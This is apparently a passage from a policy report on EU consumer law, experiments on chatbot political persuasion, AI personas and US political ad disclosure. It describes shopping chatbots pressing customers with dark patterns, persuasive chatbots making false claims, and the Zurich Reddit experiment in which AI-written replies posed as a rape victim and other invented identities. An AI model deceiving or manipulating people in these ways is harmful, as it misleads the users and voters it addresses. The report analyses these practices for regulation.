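Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers no longer suits digital markets. Domínguez de Olazábal reasons that tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, and that companies detect these states and adapt to them. Some members of the European Parliament agree. Ströbele Romero reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026) that Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, told a committee that most people can be cheated online.

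If everyone is vulnerable, though, a company can't use the category to decide whom to treat more carefully. A more useful test would be whether the company chose a message because of a weakness it had inferred in the customer. A regulator could check that in the company's records without deciding how vulnerable the customer was.

### Interfaces that deceive or manipulate

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive design by online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with a website or an app, including a shop that sells only its own stock.

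The ban may apply to conversations, though it was plainly written for menus and buttons. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, which includes a shop's chatbot. A shop that instructs its chatbot to favour high-margin shoes has made a choice about how to operate it. The word "likely" also suggests that a regulator need not prove intent, which matters if a model learned its sales tactics from training text. The meaning of "manipulate" is harder to settle. Ströbele Romero reports that the text describes dark patterns as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers, which does not explain where persuasion becomes manipulation.

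The proposal also adds a blacklist of deceptive designs to Annex I. Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the list, and Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* gives the draft's ten entries. The published list also has ten, though its wording may differ. Five of the leaked entries mainly concern page layout and subscription terms: difficult cancellation, hidden prices or renewal terms, repeated low-stock warnings at checkout, preselected extras and confusing double negatives. The other five describe practices that could also occur in a conversation.

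| Practice in the leaked draft | Example on a web page | Example from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseless claims about stock or popularity | "Only 5 left", with a full warehouse | "Everyone in your running group has these" |
| Wrongly suggesting there is no alternative | A page that hides the free option | "Nothing else we sell would fit you" |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | A button reading "No, I don't care about my knees" | "People who turn these down regret it" |
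| Constant pressure to change a decision | A new pop-up after every refusal | A new argument after every refusal |
| Fake signs that someone has made contact | A message badge with no message | "Your coach left you a note about these" |

If the shop's chatbot makes these remarks, the regulator would not have to show that they changed anyone's decision. But two of the entries could also catch honest persuasion. If the runner insists on the racing shoe, an assistant acting in her interest might tell her that it is the wrong choice for wide feet, and repeat this before she pays. Lawmakers would have to distinguish between arguing with a customer and pressing her until she gives in.

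The list in the leaked version also omits some effective techniques, including talking down competing products, as the models did in the Princeton book experiment, and giving the shop's profit more weight in a ranking. Regulators would have to prove that these techniques breach the general ban in Article 10.

The Commission could later use powers in the law to add designs to the list itself, through a delegated act. At present only the EU's legislature can change the directive's annex. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute about this power, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council. Sibony and colleagues want the power to be wider, because it covers only the digital part of the blacklist. The Commission could ban a trick on a website but not the same trick in a shop.

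### Whether an artificial persona counts as an influencer

The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products "in exchange for payment". Article 11 would require these traders to label every such communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". On online platforms, they would also have to use the platform's own tool for declaring advertisements. They could not directly urge children to buy something or to pester their parents for it. Companies that hire influencers would have to make sure the influencers comply.

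Hidden advertising is already unlawful under the current directive, and Net Influencer's *Inside the EU Coming Crackdown on Influencer Marketing* notes that guidelines count free products as payment. The proposal mainly specifies the exact label required, and the European consumer organisation BEUC supports it for that reason. Its *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) argues that people expect genuine tips from influencers, "not to be quietly sold the latest anti-wrinkle cream".

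Read literally, this definition requires the same party to be both a trader and popular, which makes Lena, the AI-generated persona who promoted a skin serum, a difficult case. Lena is popular, but she is not a trader because she is not a real person. The agency that runs her is a trader and receives payment for the post, but her followers have probably never heard of it.

A court would probably not read it that way. The agency built Lena's following and trades under her name, just as a novelist can build a readership under a pen name. The Court of Justice usually interprets consumer law in light of its purpose, and a viewer needs the label just as much when the influencer is artificial. Still, lawmakers could remove the doubt by referring to the popularity of an account or persona that a trader operates.

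The payment requirement creates a more serious gap. If the skincare company bought Lena from the agency and had its own staff make her videos, customers would pay for the serum but nobody would pay for the promotion, so on an ordinary reading Article 11 would not apply. If the company instead put Lena in a subsidiary and paid it for each video, Article 11 probably would apply, even though viewers would see the same posts.

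The company would still have to follow the general rules. The current directive requires a trader to make its commercial intent clear unless the context already does, and the annex forbids a trader to give the false impression that it is not acting for business purposes. The Commission proposes to keep both rules. If Lena praised the serum while posing as an independent fan, her owner would break the law. But the company would not have to use the prescribed wording or follow Article 11's specific rules on children. American endorsement rules avoid this problem because ownership, like payment, can be a material connection.

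The Article 11 label would identify the video as an advertisement but would not disclose that Lena is artificial. Any duty to disclose that would come from the AI Act. Ticinonews' *Stretta UE sugli influencer, stop alla pubblicità nascosta* (2026) reports that influencers could not present paid promotion as personal experience. That would rule out the caption claiming that Lena had used the serum every night for six weeks, though the existing ban on misleading practices already prohibits it.

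### Advertising based on profiling

Article 12 would restrict advertising that relies on profiling. A trader could not use such advertising to target people it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or to target anyone using special categories of data, such as health, beliefs or sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar limits on online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

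According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, its study of the policy choices, included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. Article 12 does not include this ban.

The difference would matter to the woman who saw Lena's video. If the software chose the line about hating photos because she had been reading about acne scars, Article 12 could forbid using that data, which is arguably about her health. But the software might instead infer that she dislikes how she looks from her habit of deleting most pictures of herself. Article 12 would not stop the company from showing her the same line for much the same reason, because insecurity is not a special category of data.

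In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) objects that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, "shop like crazy" or think of themselves as losers. He wants to ban all tracking and profiling for advertising and let companies advertise according to context, such as sports equipment in a fitness app. That would end much of the surveillance, but advertisers could still exploit some people. For example, an advertiser that placed Lena's video beside an article on acne scars would reach many insecure readers without profiling any of them.

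A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "legitimate business model", Ströbele Romero reports. There is also a practical argument for the narrower article. Data protection law already defines the special categories, so companies know roughly what they may not use, but there is no agreed list of vulnerabilities. The Commission did not apply this reasoning consistently, however. Article 13 would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, so companies would have to recognise vulnerable adults when they set prices. Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable.

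A regulator could still argue under the general rules that exploiting the woman's insecurity was aggressive or unfair. Without a specific ban, it would have to prove how the targeting affected her or someone like her. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that years of such case-by-case assessment have not protected people well from deceptive design, even where it was already illegal.

### Chatbots, feeds and addictive design

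The proposal would count continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a feed that keeps people scrolling, or a chatbot that keeps them talking, even if they buy nothing. Sibony and colleagues see this as confirming how interpretation of the current directive has developed.

Article 17 covers features that can lead to compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling, automatic playback, streaks and what Domínguez de Olazábal describes as "certain AI interactions". Companies would have to let users switch these features off. Punto Informatico reports that the leaked draft also had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. A separate proposal from September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, is stricter for children. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companion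 chatbots and general chatbots open to minors could not simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence.

Consumer and digital rights advocates disagree with the Commission about whether these features should be on or off by default. The Commission considered requiring companies to leave them off until users turned them on, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, answered that many adults like such features, for example streaks in apps for exercise or language learning. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that people click away.

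Virkkunen's examples are good reasons to let people have streaks, but they don't show that streaks should be on by default. Someone who wants one for her Spanish lessons can easily turn it on. The study of X suggests that defaults matter, since most participants were using the platform's default ranked feed.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that, if "excessive" use is the test, books and television might be addictive too. The first objection is the weaker one, because a consumer law can protect people's time and freedom of choice without diagnosing them. The second is stronger because "excessive" needs a standard. The most defensible standard is probably the user's own, such as whether people stay much longer than they say they want to. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes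 and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so courts have no earlier EU definition to rely on.

Endless scrolling and automatic playback affect how long people use a feed, but they do not determine which posts it shows. Older rules are more relevant to ranking. Since 2022, the current directive has required traders to disclose paid advertisements and payments for higher placement in search results. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them, which seems broad enough to include the order in which a chatbot mentions shoes. But the disclosure rule concerns payments from others, so it does not require a label in either format when the shoe shop favours the cushioned pair for its own profit.

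The proposal also covers AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch welcomes these rules, which are meant to keep people in control of automated purchases. If an agent chooses a product and pays for it, the seller may have no human decision to distort at that moment. The important influence would come earlier, when someone decides what the agent should look for and whose products it should prefer.

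### Can one law cover it all?

Industry groups argued before the proposal that the EU already had enough law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, asked for better enforcement instead of duplicate rules. It wrote that other laws strictly regulate personalised advertising and that the AI Act covers chatbots in high-risk areas. However, a chatbot that sells shoes is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act.

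The argument about enforcement is better. BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The directive had been in force for well over a decade by then. This could mean that regulators needed more power or that companies needed clearer rules, and the Commission has proposed both. Under the proposal, the Commission could itself enforce the law against some infringements that affect much of the EU, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. This is also a reason to replace the directive with a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, without national laws to implement them.

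Companies can design around specific rules. The brand that owns its persona avoids Article 11, and the advertiser that infers insecurity avoids Article 12, although the general clause would still apply to both. But general principles can take years of court rulings to become clear, as the consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) pointed out in its response to the consultation. A law with both kinds of rule therefore makes sense. Breaching one of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, and the general test would still apply to techniques that nobody had foreseen.

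The law would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a change that affects most consumer websites. More specific EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, would take precedence where they overlap with it. Because it would be a consumer law, a company that uses a chatbot to sell shoes, or to keep people talking, would have to comply, but a campaign whose chatbot argues for a candidate and sells nothing would generally fall outside it.

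## Experiments with chatbots that argue about politics

Consumer law mostly doesn't cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate, so a legislator who wants to regulate one needs a separate reason. The usual reason is that these chatbots are exceptionally good at changing people's minds. Researchers have tested this on more than 100,000 people, and their results also help show which kinds of rule would make a difference.

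### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, people first rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns some to a chatbot that argues for the statement and others to a control group, who might chat with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

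Suppose both groups start with an average of 40. The people who argued with the chatbot end at 52, and the control group ends at 43. The chatbot's effect is 9 points, not 12, because the control group's average rose by 3 points without it.

A nine-point effect is a shift in people's positions on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement, while someone who moves from 45 to 54 now agrees with it. Other researchers measure the percentage of people who support a policy, which isn't comparable with points on a scale.

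### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, each of whom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

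According to Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also varied the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about each participant.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
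|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Instructing the model to use facts made it more persuasive than any of seven alternative instructions. Two techniques from human campaigning were less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These were appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points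 on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

The software that picks replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers. A law that binds only the largest AI developers would not cover that campaign, so some duties would have to fall on whoever uses the system.

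### Voters in three elections

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

The American part of the experiment had 2,306 participants and took place before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, conversations lasted about six minutes and moved people roughly two to four points out of 100 towards the candidate they opposed. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about ten points. The American shift may have been smaller because Americans already knew Donald Trump and Kamala Harris well and felt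 strongly about them.

Changes in voting intention were less common than changes in feeling. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. A change of one in 25 could decide a close election only if a large share of the electorate had such a conversation shortly before voting.

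### How much personal data adds

Many people who worry about AI persuasion assume that its power comes from knowing the listener, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to confirm this. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than people.

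In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personal data. They tried three methods, including telling the model each person's initial rating and the reasons for it, and training it on conversations that came with demographic data. On average, the methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and none added more than one point.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 64% figure compares GPT-4 with people, not GPT-4 with and without personal data, and a debater can win most debates by small margins. The 900 participants were also split among several versions of the debate, so chance could make a modest benefit look large. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports another American experiment, in which tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic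 one.

A ban on using personal profiles in political conversations would therefore make chatbots only slightly less persuasive. It could still be worth having for other reasons, such as stopping a campaign from exploiting what it knows about a voter's illness.

Such a ban would also leave most adaptation untouched. In the 2025 experiments, a model without personal data could still read what the participant typed. If a woman writes that her rent has doubled, the chatbot can talk about rent. Louis Rosenberg's proposal to ban real-time feedback targets this kind of adaptation, but nobody has cleanly measured how much it contributes to persuasion. A conversation is both longer and more responsive than a 200-word message, and either difference could explain why it persuades better.

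### Newer models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had good reasons to try hard. The researchers did not tell the 6,923 participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
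| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

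The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

At the same length and pace, chatbots persuade about as well as a good debater, which is evidence against the idea that they exploit some hidden weakness in human psychology. But speed can affect how well a listener judges what they hear. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a participant would have to weigh more than two claims a minute. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, reasons too technical to follow fall short of rational persuasion, and the same may be true of reasons that arrive too fast to check.

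The effect also shrank with time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI's effect can be roughly compared with that of a social media feed. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the AI shifted them by half a standard deviation on the day, and less than a tenth of a standard deviation remained months later. Turning on X's ranked feed shifted policy views by 0.12 standard deviations after about seven weeks. A single conversation has a far larger effect at first, but a feed that people open every day may matter as much in the long run. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated political conversations would add up in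 the same way.

A separate experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. A model and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another pound four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

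### Comparison with campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A short campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement from an earlier survey.

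However, the chatbots had more time. The video took a minute at most, while the chatbot wrote more than 600 words in the median conversation. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades voters more than an advertisement does, but not that it persuades them more per minute.

Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that more facts always persuade more people. Telling the models to use facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others. The largest shifts came in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition. That may be partly because chatbots make such suggestions to people who are already starting to agree.

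### Persuasion and accuracy

Chatbots that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

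The error rate alone understates the problem, because the most persuasive versions also made more claims. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. Conversations with the most persuasive versions averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the *Nature* experiments, told Science News that a chatbot needing a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

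Accuracy is a promising basis for a rule because a campaign could remove most of its chatbot's false claims and might lose little persuasive power. The rule would also address a harm that listeners cannot prevent themselves. In the 2026 experiments, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Someone would have to check the claims before they reached voters, and only the companies and campaigns behind the chatbot can do that.

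An accuracy rule would not prevent one-sided arguments. A chatbot could give a voter dozens of true statements about crimes by immigrants without mentioning how rare such crimes are. The rule might also affect parties unequally. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be factual. Commenting on the results, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggested that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the information the models contain. If a regulator found more violations on one side, that side would probably accuse the fact-checker of bias, especially if it was another language model.

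### What labels do

Labelling AI-written messages is one of the most popular proposals, but it does not seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people messages about policies and told some that an AI had written them, others that a person had, and others nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the messages moved people's opinions, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they would share them.

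Labels also make little difference in conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of the same chatbot when it introduced itself as an AI and when it introduced itself as a human. It found no difference, either immediately or five weeks later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

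Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased may work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was biased.

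People apparently discount an argument when they distrust its source, and learning that the source is a machine doesn't make them distrust it. A legislator who wants disclosure to affect persuasion should therefore require a chatbot to reveal who is paying for it and what they want, as well as disclosing that it is an AI. But in the ChatGPT experiment, the warning made people less likely to correct a mistake, because the model was arguing for the consensus among economists. A politician could use a similar warning to discredit any chatbot that contradicts her.

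Labeling a chatbot as AI lets people decide whether to talk to a machine, even if the label doesn't change how persuasive the chatbot is. It can also prevent deception about who is speaking, which was the main complaint about the best-known experiment conducted outside a survey.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can mark the replies that changed their minds. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than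 a thousand replies.

On some of the accounts, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent. In a draft of their findings, the researchers claimed that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often people marked their views as changed. They also wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the replies.

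The evidence for the claim about persuasiveness is weak. The human replies came from whoever happened to answer, including people who put in little effort. The invented life stories may also explain part of the effect, since readers are likely to give special weight to a rape victim's opinion about sexual violence. The researchers never published the results, so others could not examine the comparison properly.

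The experiment shows that a small team could run undisclosed AI accounts in a busy political forum for four months. Unlike the survey participants, the forum's users did not know they were taking part in research.

When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the ethics committee at the researchers' university had told them the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended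 changes, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers.

A labelling rule would have been useful here, because nobody would believe that a labelled AI account had survived a rape. The accounts resemble Lena, the AI persona that claimed to have used a skin serum, in this respect. A rule based on personal data or accuracy would have been less suitable, since a reply can make no false claim about policy and still deceive people about the experience behind it. But any such rule would be hard to enforce against people willing to break it. The forum already had rules against such accounts, and neither its moderators nor Reddit knew about them until the experiment was over.

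### Getting voters to talk

Researchers can pay people to argue with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find willing voters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what this would cost. In surveys of 10,417 people, they had found older Claude models about as persuasive as campaign videos, with a lasting gain of about five percentage points in support.

They then spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 20 conversations win one lasting supporter, as a five-point gain implies, each supporter costs about $74. Offering participants a dollar lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a supporter through video advertisements costs $100.

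The figure for advertisements depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain at home, where people pay less attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At 1%, an advertisement that costs 5 cents per viewer wins one supporter for every 2,000 viewers, or $100 each. At 14%, it would win one for every 143 viewers, or about $7 each. The researchers made no similar reduction for the chatbot. Their estimate is useful as a cautious upper limit on the threat from chatbots, but it is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

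Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73, less than 1%, wrote at least two messages. Those who did may have been unusually interested in politics or open to persuasion. Newer models are more persuasive, but that does not make voters more willing to spend ten minutes arguing with one.

This is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will soon replace advertising, but a weaker reason to ignore conversational persuasion altogether, because some organisations don't need to recruit users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that gave its assistant a political slant would pay nothing extra to reach its existing users.

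Researchers have also studied chatbots that were not instructed to persuade. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary political discussions with language models would affect how 935 American voters divided their support between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it among the evidence that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views. The user might not even raise politics. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. This kind of influence is closer to that of the disloyal shopping assistant than to that of a canvasser at the door, and a law that covers only campaigns' own chatbots would miss it.

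### Regulating by measured effect

Researchers can measure how far a chatbot shifts opinions, so a regulator could require companies to do the same and set a limit on the effect, for feeds as well as chatbots. But the result depends on how a company runs the test. The AI in the 2026 experiments would score far higher on the day of the conversation than months later. The instructions given to a chatbot also change the effect, so a company could pass the test with one set and a campaign could then use another. Results from paid participants may also exaggerate the effect on people who can close the chat window.

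A limit on persuasiveness would also penalise good arguments. If a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence, a large effect is a success. A chatbot that overwhelms voters with false statistics could have an equally large effect. In the United States, such a limit would conflict with the Supreme Court's view in *Sorrell* that the state may not burden speech because it is too persuasive.

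Slowing the chatbots down was the only change that brought them level with the coached debaters, and legislators could in theory require it. A limit on length might be tolerable for a campaign's text messages, but it would be absurd for a general assistant, which people use partly to get a lot of information quickly.

A measured effect is more useful for deciding which systems to scrutinize. A regulator could require anyone who runs a political chatbot at scale to test how much it shifts opinions when given the instructions it will actually use. If it shifted them much more than an ordinary campaign advertisement, the operator would have to check a sample of its claims, publish the error rate and keep the conversations for inspection. The operator could keep running a persuasive chatbot but would have to correct it if it was inaccurate. The records would be sensitive because they would show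 what thousands of voters believe and which arguments moved them. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

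## AI personas and political advertising law

In late 2025 an Instagram account began posting pictures of a young woman presented as an Army soldier named Jessica Foster. They showed her posing with a fighter jet, wearing camouflage in the desert and crossing a tarmac with Donald Trump. Within four months the account had more than a million followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that there was no public record of her service and that experts thought someone had probably made her with an AI image generator. How American law treats such an account depends on who runs it and who pays for it, and Foster's followers had little chance of knowing either.

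Campaigns also used AI in ordinary advertisements before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. The project thinks its figure is too low, because AI is hard to detect. The sum is only about 1.3% of the $10.4 billion to $10.8 billion that forecasters expected campaigns to spend.

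Some of these ads were plainly satire. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes one in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operates a robotic party machine that picks his successor. Others could pass for real footage. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a video of a US Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) found that candidates used AI to flatter themselves and to make opponents look bad, though there was no clear evidence that this would bring out voters.

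Suppose that Lena, the AI persona that advertised a skin serum, makes a political video. She tells her followers that her mother lost her job when the local plant closed, and that a candidate called Ruiz was the only politician who came to help. The story is invented. In the first version of this case, Ruiz's campaign pays the agency behind Lena $10,000 for the video. In the second, Lena belongs to a retired teacher who admires Ruiz, makes the same video with cheap software and posts it without being paid. In the third, the campaign pays again, and a language model answers everyone who writes to Lena, arguing for Ruiz in thousands of private conversations.

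### Who has to say "paid for by"

US federal law requires a "paid for by" notice on some political messages. Political committees, including candidates' campaign organisations, must put the notice on their websites, bulk email and public advertising. If the candidate did not authorise an advertisement, the notice must say so. Others need one mainly when their advertising expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate, or asks for contributions.

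The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, counts an online message as public advertising only if someone paid to place it on another person's website, app or advertising platform. If Ruiz's campaign buys a thirty-second ad before a YouTube video, the ad needs the notice. The rule fits badly when the campaign pays an agency to post on Lena's own account. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) write in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that FEC notices usually do not apply to influencers' posts, and that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on sponsored posts does not apply to political ones. Lena's operators would therefore have to disclose a payment for praising a serum, but usually not one for praising a candidate for Congress.

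The campaign does have to report its spending to the FEC, but the report may name only the agency and may not appear until weeks after voters have seen the video. If the campaign also paid Instagram to show the video to more people, the video would probably need the notice, because Instagram would then be receiving a fee.

The retired teacher does not have to give voters any notice, because FEC rules exempt individuals' unpaid online political activity, even if they coordinate it with a campaign. The exemption also covers ordinary costs such as computers and software. The FEC adopted it in 2006 with bloggers in mind. It sensibly let people write about politics as a hobby without needing an election lawyer, but bloggers then could not use AI to generate a photo of an invented soldier beside the president.

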